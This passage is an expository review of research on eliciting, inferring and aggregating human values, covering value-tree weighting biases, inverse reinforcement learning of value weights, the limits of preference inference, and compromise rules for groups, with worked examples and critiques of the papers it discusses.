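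It may be better to ask members how much fairness matters to them than to calculate its importance from its parts. Members could then divide that importance among the forms of fairness in shares that add up to one. An irrelevant property would get a share of zero and would not affect the importance of the values above it. This gives up the idea that a general value's importance comes from its parts, but that idea is doubtful because people can be surer that fairness matters than of what it requires.

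Asking people doesn't entirely remove the problem, because their answers can also depend on how the values are divided up. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, studied how splitting an objective into more detailed ones affects weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, report that early experiments suggested an objective gets more weight when it is split. They warn, though, that averages over large groups don't describe individuals and tend towards equal weights.

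*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the explanation that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. If a uHelp member divides 100 points among fairness, privacy and the care of children, fairness starts at about 33. If the form instead splits fairness into reciprocity and fair treatment, each of the four items starts at 25, so the two forms of fairness start with a total of 50. The paper builds a model on this idea to estimate and correct the bias. A second explanation, in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, is that people's numbers mostly reflect the order of their priorities rather than their strength. One could give each version of the form to half of uHelp's members and compare the results.

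### From importance to alignment

Importance also enters Osman and d'Inverno's measure of how well the behaviour of a person or group accords with a set of values. They multiply the importance $w_i$ of each property by the degree $s_i$ to which the behaviour satisfies it, add up the results and divide by the number of properties, $n$:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{w_1s_1+w_2s_2+\dots+w_ns_n}{n}$$

Their imagined community scores 0.5 on $p_1$, which has an importance of 1, and 0.9 on $p_3$, which has an importance of 0.5, so the result is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475.

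The formula divides by the number of properties instead of their total weight, so a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75. Someone who assumed the maximum was 1 would think a community scoring 0.475 was doing worse than it is. Irrelevant properties also lower the score. By definition, a context-based taxonomy keeps every node of the general one, including $p_2$, which has an importance of 0. Counting $p_2$ would make the alignment 0.95 / 3, or about 0.32. Osman and d'Inverno get 0.475 only by leaving out $p_2$, as they do when they hide irrelevant branches, a step they describe as optional.

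Dividing by the total weight would solve both problems. The example would come to 0.95 / 1.5, or about 0.63, with or without $p_2$, and perfect behaviour would score 1. If a group opposed some values, one would have to add up the weights without their minus signs, since weights of 1 and −1 would otherwise sum to zero.

Osman and d'Inverno also suggest multiplying each property's contribution by the number of paths that lead to it from the top of the taxonomy. A property under equal treatment, for example, would get extra weight because equal treatment is a form of both equality and social justice. This would make the result depend even more on how someone drew the taxonomy.

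### Estimating importance from choices and reasons

All these calculations need starting numbers. One way to get them without asking people to rate values is to look at what people choose and how they explain their choices. In 2022, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues tried this in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, using the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, one of the two Dutch consultations behind Axies. Each of the 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policy options and could give a reason for each option they supported. Of the participants, 876 gave at least one reason, for a total of 3,229 comments.

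Four annotators identified 18 values in the comments, and the researchers kept the five that came up at least 250 times. They counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 comments on that option mentioned it. To estimate someone's priorities from choices alone, they scored each value by adding up the points the person had put on the options it was relevant to. In the table, which uses an example from a later paper, 1 means relevant and the numbers in brackets are one participant's points.

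| Value | Municipality leads (10) | Residents do it themselves (20) | Market decides (30) | Large-scale sites (20) | Storage (0) | Major supplier (20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

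Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it scores 100 and comes first for every participant, whatever they choose. The table also gives every relevant value a 1, regardless of how many annotations concerned it. On the option of letting the municipality lead, 349 annotations concerned leadership and 35 concerned self-determination.

The researchers then used the reasons to correct the estimates. They relied on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that someone who values a thing treats it as a reason when deciding. If Alice never considers online privacy when she decides what to share, she probably doesn't value it. Siebert and colleagues infer that a value which influenced a choice should appear in the explanation of that choice, and they make three corrections:

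1. If someone's reasons for two options point to opposite priorities, they treat each value as irrelevant to the option where the person didn't mention it.
2. If someone mentions a value but not one that ranks above it, they treat the unmentioned value as irrelevant to that option.
3. If two values tie and the person mentioned only one of them, that one goes first.

Suppose the participant in the table wrote a single comment, which supported the market option and mentioned only leadership. The second correction removes the 30 market points from cost-effectiveness and cooperation. Cost-effectiveness and nature then tie at 70, followed by leadership at 60, cooperation at 50 and self-determination at 30, so leadership moves from fourth place to third.

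To test the estimates, two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' choices and comments and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. The combined method matched their judgments 3.31 times as well as choices alone did. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of 2.64. Its table also corrects an entry in the earlier table, which had listed cooperation as relevant to large-scale sites on the basis of only 17 comments.

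Both figures are less impressive than they sound. They cover only the 122 comparisons on which the evaluators agreed, out of 269 that both had made. The method that used only choices was also easy to beat, because it always put cost-effectiveness first. Counting how often each person mentioned a value did about as well as the combined method, so the choices seem to have added little. The evaluators had also read the comments, which probably favoured the methods that used comments.

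Choices and reasons produced very different average rankings of the participants' values. Leadership came last when the researchers used only choices and first when they used only reasons. People may have written about leadership because the most popular option offered someone taking charge, not because they cared about it more than cost. A participant might also leave out cost-effectiveness because it seems too obvious to mention, but the second correction would count the omission against that value.

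If a person's choices and stated reasons disagree, the program could ask which interpretation is right. Suppose a resident supports a subsidy for solar panels, which the program associates with sustainability, but writes only about saving money. The program may have misread the comment, or the resident may support the policy for reasons other than sustainability. Liscio and colleagues propose that the program start with the people whose value rankings from choices and from comments differ most, and ask them whether it has understood their comments. They measure the difference by adding two points for each pair of values in opposite order and one point for each pair that ties in only one ranking. With five values, the total can reach 20, and the average in this consultation was 8.

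The researchers tested the idea in a simulation, without going back to the participants. When the program selected someone, it received the labels that annotators had already given that person's comments. It used these labels to train a Dutch language model to recognise values, starting with 10 per cent of the participants and adding 39 more in each round. The strategy did no better than picking people at random. One reason may be that it tended to pick people who had written few comments. When someone has few comments, many of their values tie, so the ranking based on comments differs greatly from the one based on choices, but the model also has little to learn from.

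The simulation couldn't test how people respond when someone points out the conflict, which is the most promising part of the proposal. The resident might correct the program, change his choice, or realise that he cares more about money than he had thought. Any of these responses would be more informative than a third party's label.

### Asking about importance directly

Surveys have an advantage over this method because everyone answers about every value. In the Dutch consultation, 500 participants gave no reasons, and participants' choices among the six options couldn't reveal anything about values that weren't at stake in energy policy, such as honesty. Surveys also don't have to ask about importance in the abstract. In the European Social Survey's version, documented by the German social science institute GESIS, people rate how much a description is "like me" on a six-point scale.

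The main objection is that the answers may be hypothetical. A uHelp member can rate fairness at 7 and still ask for help every day. Liscio and colleagues note in their work on value inference that people can often express their values only in concrete situations. The consultation was more concrete than a values survey but still partly hypothetical, because supporting an expensive policy cost the participants nothing. For uHelp, the best test of a member's stated priorities would be whether they accept an inconvenient request.

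The weights also depend on how people are asked. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) compared five methods, including stating numbers directly and "swing" weighting, where people imagine the worst result on everything and say which improvement they would want most. The methods rest on the same theory but gave different weights. A difference of 0.05 between two values in a single survey is therefore weak evidence that a group ranks one above the other.

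Using a chatbot to ask people about their values could introduce a further error. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), some people discussed a dilemma with a language model, while others read a fixed list of considerations written by AI. One such dilemma might be whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner wants to stay. The conversations temporarily shifted people's reported priorities towards a more personal focus. A program that interviews a group's members about their values should therefore collect their ratings before the conversation starts, and perhaps again a few weeks later.

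## Can values and their importance be learned from behaviour?

Siebert and colleagues had only one set of choices from each participant in the energy consultation. Someone who works beside a colleague for a month sees him make hundreds of choices, and a program that reads the company's records could find thousands. That many choices might seem enough to work out what he values, and how much, without asking him to rate anything.

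### Learning from actions and from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to maximise the total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes how someone acts, assumes that he is acting roughly as well as he can, and looks for rewards that would make those actions the best ones. If a driver always takes the motorway although it is longer, a reward for saving time could explain his choice, but a reward for short distances could not.

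Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead. A person says which of two courses of action, such as two routes, is better. The program then looks for rewards that give the preferred one a higher total.

An agent's comparisons between options can reveal preferences that its actions don't. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that always picks the same one of three options. Any rewards that rank that option highest fit the behaviour, so an observer can't tell from the behaviour which of the other two the agent prefers, but could tell from a single comparison between them.

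### One reward for each value

Inverse reinforcement learning normally produces one reward function, a rule that gives each action in each situation a single number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn a separate reward function for each value, and then learn how much weight each agent gives each value. They start from an existing list of values, for instance one drawn up with Axies, so their program can't identify values missing from it.

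They describe the setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations (states), a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In a road network, each stretch of road is a state, and the driver's action is to choose the next stretch. With $R_v(s,a)$ for the reward that value $v$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$, the alignment of a whole route $\tau$ with that value is the sum of the rewards along it. Agent $j$ then judges the route by a weighted sum over the values:

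$$A_v(\tau)=\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau}R_v(s,a)\qquad A_j(\tau)=\sum_v w_{j,v}\,A_v(\tau)$$

The weights can't be negative, so an agent can be indifferent to a value but not opposed to it.

The reward functions together form the grounding, which the researchers assume all agents share. Drivers may disagree about how much sustainability matters, but not about which routes are sustainable. Sharing a grounding makes the agents' weights comparable. If one uHelp member understood fairness as giving back and another as an equal division of labour, a fairness weight of 0.6 would mean something different for each.

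The program learns the grounding first. For each value, experts compare pairs of routes and say how much better one is than the other, as a number $y$ between 0 and 1:

$$y=\frac{e^{A_v(\tau)}}{e^{A_v(\tau)}+e^{A_v(\tau')}}$$

Two equally sustainable routes give 0.5, and routes with alignments of −1 and −2 give about 0.73. A neural network predicts $y$ for each pair and adjusts its rewards until the predictions match the experts' answers. The size of the difference matters because agents trade values off against each other. A ranking alone would show that one route is more sustainable, but not whether this makes up for an extra ten minutes.

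The next step is to estimate each agent's weights through inverse reinforcement learning. The program starts with initial weights, computes how an agent with those weights would act, and compares this with how the real agent acts. If the real driver uses quiet residential streets more often than the simulated driver, the program raises the weight of comfort and repeats the comparison.

### Two simulated tests

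One test involves a simulated firefighter in a burning high-rise, with 1,200 possible states and seven actions. The values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible). The other test uses 714 stretches of road in Shanghai, and its values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program received 10,000 comparisons for each value in the firefighter test and 7,000 in the road test.

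The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the share of random pairs of trajectories (sequences of actions, such as routes) for which the program correctly predicted the agent's preference.

| Agent and values | True weights | Learned weights | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 99.4% |
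| Driver (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| Driver (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| Driver (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

The driver in the fourth row doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the program gave it a weight of 0.148. The program still predicted his routes, because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights lead to the same routes. The error hardly matters for predicting traffic, but someone trying to identify the driver's values would wrongly conclude that he cares about the environment.

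Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared results based on the learned grounding with results based on the true one, but did not compare their method with anyone else's. The conditions were also favourable, because the simulated agents followed exactly the kind of weighted sum that the program was designed to find, and the program was given each agent's complete rule for acting instead of a sample of its actions. The tests show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, though even then it can get the weights wrong if two values are correlated. They do not show whether real people fit those assumptions.

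The method also needs a lot of data. At a minute per comparison, an expert would need more than 160 hours to make 10,000 comparisons for one value. The researchers prove that far fewer can be enough if the reward is a simple weighted sum of measurable features. With the three features of the roads (fuel, discomfort and time), exact comparisons among four well-chosen routes would be enough. But nobody knows in advance whether a value has this form, and professionalism in the firefighter test doesn't have it.

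One of the rules for professionalism also seems to contain a mistake. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but in their accepted manuscript the score for evacuating people is 1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge, which falls as knowledge rises. The test is still valid because the program only had to recover whatever rule the researchers had written. But the mistake resembles the one in the uHelp formula for balanced give and take, and it is a reason to learn groundings from people's judgments instead of writing them by hand.

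### How little one choice reveals

Suppose a colleague has to choose between two ways of doing a job. Option A scores 3 on safety and 1 on speed, and option B scores 1 on safety and 2 on speed. If safety has weight $w$ for him and speed has weight $1-w$, the totals are

$$A:\ 3w+(1-w)=1+2w\qquad B:\ w+2(1-w)=2-w$$

He prefers A if $w$ is greater than 1/3, so choosing A shows only that his weight for safety exceeds 1/3. The weight could be 1, meaning he cares only about safety, or 0.4, meaning he cares somewhat more about speed. Another choice can narrow the range. If he chooses an option that scores 1 on safety and 3 on speed over one that scores 2 on safety and 1 on speed, his weight for safety must be below 2/3.

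These limits depend on the units. If someone measures safety in units half as large, A scores 6 on safety and B scores 2. The totals become $1+5w$ and 2, so choosing A now shows only that $w$ exceeds 1/5. The colleague's choice is the same, but it no longer rules out a weight of 0.25. A weight is a rate of exchange between values, so it can't be interpreted without knowing the unit of each value.

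A change of units can even reverse a recommendation. In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability prefers the motorway, which totals −5.4 against −5.6 for the city route. If a navigation app measures efficiency in units half as large, the efficiency scores double. With the same weights of 2 and 1, the motorway then totals −9.6 and the city route −9.2, so the app recommends the city route.

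In the Shanghai test, the researchers put the three values on similar scales by dividing each route's cost under a value by the highest cost under that value. This is sensible, but it ties the weights to a particular map. If the city added a very slow road that doubled the longest travel time, the time scores of all the other routes would halve, and efficiency would need twice the weight relative to the other values to describe the same driver.

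The way experts use a rating scale can change the units too. When exact values of $y$ are unavailable, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest calculating them from ratings on a fixed scale. Ratings of 4 and 2 give a $y$ of 0.88, and ratings of 8 and 4 on a longer scale give 0.98, so the program would learn a difference twice as large from the second pair. This does no harm if it happens equally for every value. But if experts use the whole scale for safety and only the middle of it for speed, the program will exaggerate differences in safety and, to explain the same choices, give safety too low a weight. Two hospitals' weights for autonomy are therefore comparable only if both use the same grounding and units.

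### Values or mistakes?

Observing more choices can narrow the range of possible weights, but only if we assume that the colleague chooses what he values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what behaviour reveals without that assumption. It models a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what he wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all his biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$.

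Suppose a help desk employee ends every call within three minutes. He may value speed and be good at achieving it. He may value long, patient conversations but be so bad at pursuing his aims that he always does the opposite. Or he may value nothing and act purely from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, including calls nobody has observed.

Most people would reject the second and third explanations as far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a program can't reject them by preferring simple explanations. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Putting a minus sign in front of both $p$ and $R$ changes the explanation from a man who succeeds at speed to a man who always fails at patience, and it adds almost nothing to the length.

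The explanation from habit is even simpler. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour, and the explanation from habit is hardly longer than that. A sensible explanation also has to specify the employee's biases, such as how badly he misjudges the length of a call. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that this makes it longer. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity can't separate a person's values from their opposite.

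Researchers often handle this problem by assuming that people are roughly rational. They usually model the probability of an action as rising exponentially with its value to the person, so he makes small mistakes often and serious ones rarely. This rules out the possibility that he always fails to do what he values. But many human errors are systematic. A uHelp volunteer who underestimates how long every errand takes will be late every time, and a program that treats all errors as random will infer that he doesn't care about punctuality. Researchers have built models of particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but they have to know which bias to look for.

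Observing people in varied situations helps to separate values that otherwise favour the same choices. If the Shanghai drivers also used roads where saving time takes more fuel, a program could distinguish efficiency from sustainability. It still couldn't rule out the man who always fails, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what he would do in every situation.

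They illustrate the difficulty with a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. Seeing her play when she knows Bob's cards would probably show which explanation is right, but only if we assume she acts sensibly. Another way is to look at how she reaches her decision. This may be possible if Alice is a program whose variables mean what their names suggest, but it is much harder if she is a person.

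Asking Alice for her reasons is easier, and Siebert and colleagues used people's reasons in a similar way. But her answer is also behaviour, and we have to assume that she knows her reasons and reports them honestly. People's views of their own rationality aren't very stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

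Each of these replies adds an assumption about people that behaviour alone can't support. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and hope that a few simple assumptions will be enough. They note that people often agree about what someone wants and when he is being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions. The result therefore seems a smaller obstacle for a human newcomer, who already has these assumptions, than for a program whose designers have to supply them.

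*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) questions whether people have fixed preferences to discover. It argues that people construct their preferences from memories, identity and the social context. If so, the weights that fit an employee at the help desk may not fit him at home or in another job. This matters less for predicting how he will behave at the help desk. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also plan to study weights that depend on context, such as those of a driver who generally prefers efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas.

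### Why someone values something

A program can correctly estimate how much a person values something without knowing why. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that not knowing the reason makes the person's other values harder to predict. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated against flu. A program that observes this might give vaccination a high reward, but Miriam wants the vaccination only because she doesn't want flu, as she would say if asked.

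De Font-Reaulx proposes to calculate the value of an outcome $o$ from its intrinsic value $r(o)$ and the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_i$:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

The impact of $o$ on $x$ is the expected value with respect to $x$ if $o$ happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. If she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 20 to 5 per cent, being vaccinated is worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her. If she then learns that she is already immune, the vaccine's value drops to zero, but a program that had stored only the number 15 would keep booking appointments for her.

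Knowing people's reasons also helps predict how they would react to situations that have never come up. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, because he can infer it from the stranger's wish to stay healthy. Similarly, a newcomer to uHelp could predict that the parents would object if the app published their addresses, even though it never has.

The model with one reward per value partly meets this objection. It can represent whether a driver chose a route for comfort or for sustainability, which a single number could not. It can also represent actions as means to an end. In the firefighter test, preparing equipment scores −0.1 on proximity, but it can still be worth doing for someone who cares only about saving lives, because it can prevent an injury that would end the rescue. Miriam's vaccination would fit the model in the same way if the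 reward for health depended on whether she had flu.

But the model can't represent one value as a means to another. One driver may want to save time so he can collect his daughter, and another because he hates sitting in traffic. Both get a high weight for efficiency, though only the first will slow down once his daughter is home. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their hierarchy of values is "flat" and suggest combining it with the value taxonomy of Osman and d'Inverno. The taxonomy would help relate general values to specific ones, but it wouldn't distinguish the two drivers, because its links show that one value is a form of another, not that one serves another.

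The model also assumes that agents are right about the effects of their actions. De Font-Reaulx uses the person's own beliefs instead. If Miriam refuses the vaccine because she wrongly thinks it useless, his formula gives the vaccine a value of zero for her, however much she dreads flu. A program that assumed she knew the true risks would infer that she doesn't care much about her health. His proposal would avoid this mistake, but he hasn't tested it, and it requires finding out what people believe as well as what they do.

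### Conviction or fear of sanctions?

In a group, people's conduct also depends on how they expect others to respond. Suppose an employee at the help desk checks every caller's identity twice. The second check takes time worth 2 points to him. If he skips it, there is an even chance that his manager will notice and impose a penalty worth 6 points. That is an expected loss of 3 points, so the second check is worthwhile even if he doesn't care about privacy. If he also does it when nobody could catch him skipping it, the privacy it protects must be worth more than 2 points to him.

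In the setting Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe, breaking a norm can lead, with some probability, to a state in which the agent is punished. The program can account for this if the punishment lowers the agent's score on one of the listed values. But if the list contains only privacy and speed, it leaves out the employee's fear of losing his job, and the program may attribute his caution to a concern for privacy. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) instead adds norms to the agents' reward function, separately from what each agent wants for itself.

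People seem to separate norms from desires partly by observing several individuals. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people treat desires as personal and norms as shared by everyone in a setting. A diner who returns his tray in an unfamiliar cafeteria may just like doing so, but a norm becomes more likely if another diner then scolds someone for leaving a tray behind.

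Observing a whole group can also add to the ambiguity. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or hunt hares separately. If both hunt the stag, and both are acting in their own interest, an observer can infer that neither would gain by switching to hares alone, but not how they would fare if both hunted hares. Similarly, if every uHelp member gives as much help as they take, this shows at most that nobody would gain by being the only greedy member. The members may all value fairness, or all fear losing the others' goodwill.

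One remedy is to observe the same people in different company. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to separate what an agent wants for itself from its concern for others. In a group of $n$ agents, they write agent $i$'s overall reward as

$$R_i=r_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}r_k$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\lambda_i$ its altruism. An agent with $\lambda_i=1$ cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, one with $\lambda_i=0$ is selfish, and one with a negative $\lambda_i$ wants to harm the others.

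If a program observes someone in only one group, it can misjudge both his altruism and what he or the others want, and still explain his behaviour because the two errors cancel out. They no longer cancel out when he works with different people. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups is enough to determine its altruism exactly, and its own rewards up to a constant, if the agents respond to one another as the theory assumes.

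In simulated three-player games, they measured errors on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is equivalent to random guessing. Their best method had an error of 0.024 for altruism when it observed four agents in all four possible groups, and 0.352 when it observed one group for the same total time. Two existing methods, which could use only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313. Observing different groups isn't always necessary, since another of their methods had an error of 0.059 with a single group, but that method was less reliable in four-player games.

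They also simulated a kitchen in which slightly hostile chefs work in pairs, and replaced one chef with an AI partner meant to help the other. When the partner relied on rewards inferred by one of the existing methods, making it more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because those rewards did not match what the chef wanted.

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each agent knows what the others want and is equally altruistic towards all of them. They don't model fear of sanctions, but the same approach should work for it. If the employee at the help desk checks identities twice under a strict manager and once under a lenient one, he is probably responding to the manager. If he checks twice under both, he is more likely to care about privacy, unless he fears some other penalty.

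Inferring a person's values from his behaviour requires knowing what he expects of others. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) infer each individual's rewards from recorded behaviour, and find different rewards for leaders and followers among animals foraging together. They look for rewards that are compatible with the behaviour and don't claim to find the true ones. To separate an individual's preferences from its expectations, they assume that it expects the others to behave as they actually do. People in organisations often have wrong expectations of each other. Under this assumption, an employee who hurries callers along because he wrongly believes that his colleagues despise slow work would appear to value speed himself. Asking him how he thinks they would react to a long call could reveal his mistaken belief.

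## What are the group's values when its members disagree?

Suppose three nurses on a hospital ward have to trade safety off against speed. A program infers from their behaviour that the first nurse gives safety a weight of 0.2, the second 0.3 and the third 0.9, with the remainder going to speed. Even if all three weights are right, they don't determine what the ward as a whole values. One could look for a single compromise, describe the ward as two camps, or let the nurses reach an agreement.

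### One compromise

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the compromise that lies closest to the members' own numbers. If $x_i$ is member $i$'s weight for a value and $w_i$ is that member's influence, the group's weight is the $x$ that minimises

$$U_p(x)=\left(\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-x|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Statisticians call this $\ell_p$-regression, and algorithms can solve it for any $p$ from 1 upwards. The choice of $p$ determines how much a large distance counts compared with several small ones.

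With $p=1$ and equal influence, the formula minimises the total distance, which gives the median, 0.3. The distances are then 0.1, 0 and 0.6, or 0.7 in total. Moving to 0.4 would bring the result closer to the third nurse's value but raise the total to 0.8. With $p=2$ the formula minimises squared distances and gives the mean. At $p=\infty$ only the largest distance matters, so the answer is halfway between the two extremes. The last column shows what happens if the third nurse reports 1.0 instead of 0.9.

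| What the formula minimises | Third nurse reports 0.9 | Third nurse reports 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance ($p=1$) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Squared distance ($p=2$) | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Largest distance ($p=\infty$) | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call the first answer utilitarian and the last egalitarian, because the last does the most for the member who is worst off. But the worst-off member here is whoever is furthest from the others, and that person may not be disadvantaged in any other way. The third nurse could be a junior whom everyone ignores or the head of the ward. The last answer also doesn't depend on how many members hold each view. If 99 nurses gave safety 0.2 and one gave it 0.9, the answer would still be 0.55. A minority in the middle has no influence on it.

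Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, recommend the egalitarian rule for cases where a minority's needs would otherwise go unmet. For example, in a city's budget vote, a proposal to replace stairs with ramps may never win enough support, even though it would greatly improve some people's lives. They also warn that the rule can lead to a result far from what most members want.

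The egalitarian rule is also easy to exploit. If the third nurse wants 0.9, reporting 1.0 brings the result closer to it. The first nurse can respond by reporting 0, which makes the result 0.5 whatever the nurses actually want. With $p=1$, neither nurse gains by misreporting. Any report above 0.3 from the third nurse leaves the median unchanged, and a lower one could only move it further from what he wants. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single misreport can significantly change the egalitarian result. An honest error can do the same. If a program has overestimated one member's weight, the egalitarian rule may base half its answer on the mistake.

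A compromise between members' weights can also lead to a decision that only a minority wants. In the last section's example of two ways to do a job, anyone whose weight for safety exceeds 1/3 prefers the safer way. Two of the three nurses prefer the faster way, but the mean and the egalitarian answer both lead to the safer one. Abia and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the value system whose decisions differ least from those of the members. They have not yet built such a method, and expect it to work best when there are few possible decisions.

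Taking the mean also requires putting everyone's weights on the same scale, and the choice of scale affects the result. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's weights so that their squares add up to one, then averages them across stakeholders. Another option is to make the weights themselves add up to one. Suppose one person cares only about a first value and another cares equally about that value and a second. If each person's weights add up to one, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, a ratio of 3 to 1. If the squares add up to one, the ratio is about 2.4 to 1, because this scaling gives more influence to people who care about several values.

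### A compromise between 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried their method on European Values Study survey data, using two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's weight for religiosity was the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, and its weight for permissiveness was one minus that share. The religiosity weights ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia.

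The method also combines people's interpretations of values, since the same action can promote a value in one culture but not in another. Wearing black to a funeral shows respect in Western countries, while some Asian cultures favour white. The researchers therefore recorded how religious and non-religious respondents in each country judged adoption by same-sex couples and divorce, on a scale from −1 to 1, and aggregated these judgments separately from the weights. The table shows some of the results.

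| Influence of each country | $p$ | Weight of religiosity | Adoption, religious view | Adoption, non-religious view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.288 | −0.054 |
| Equal | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.158 | −0.077 |
| By population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 |
| By population | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.158 | −0.077 |

Europe's "consensus" prefers permissiveness and accepts adoption only if large countries count for more and $p$ is 1. At $p=\infty$ the influences $w_i$ drop out of the formula, so population makes no difference. The weight of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia's and Czechia's weights, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

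Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude that religiosity comes first for every $p$ when countries have equal influence. For $p=1$, this ranking depends on an arbitrary choice among equally good results. With an even number of countries, any number between the two middle values gives the same total distance, and those values are 0.48 (Lithuania) and 0.51 (Russia). A result of 0.49 would have been as good as 0.504, but it would have put permissiveness first.

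The egalitarian result can be arbitrary too. The countries differ most over how non-religious people judge adoption, from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so any compromise is at least 0.775 away from some country. Because the formula counts only the largest distance, the other judgments can take any values that keep every country within 0.775. The published figure for the non-religious view of divorce is 0.234, but anything between roughly 0 and 0.3 would fit the formula equally well.

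The study was meant only as an illustration, and readers can learn little about Europeans from it. Its weights are shares of people, so they don't measure how important a value is to those people. Religion gets the same weight in a country where half the people are devout and half are indifferent as in one where it is fairly important to half and not very important to the rest.

With more than two values, the group's preferences can also form a circle. The method records how strongly each member prefers one value to another, with 0.5 for indifference, and combines the members' numbers for each pair separately. Suppose one nurse ranks safety above speed above kindness, another speed above kindness above safety, and the third kindness above safety above speed, all with a strength of 0.75. With $p=1$ the ward prefers safety to speed, speed to kindness and kindness to safety, each at 0.75. With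 $p=2$ the circle is the same, but each preference has a strength of 0.58. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version that combines each value's position in the members' rankings. This version can't produce a circle, and here it gives a three-way tie.

### Is the outlier really an outlier?

Before giving extra influence to a member whose values seem far from the group's, one should check that they really are. Liscio and colleagues suggest how a program could do this for Amber, the participant in their COVID-19 example whose estimated values differed from the society's.

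The program can check whether its list of values is incomplete by showing Amber the values it found in her arguments and asking what is missing. If it may have misjudged her priorities, perhaps because she wrote very little, it can ask why she voted for a particular proposal. If she still insists that her values are the same as everyone else's, the aggregation needs to be re-examined. Amber really disagrees with the group only if the difference remains after these checks, in which case nothing needs correcting.

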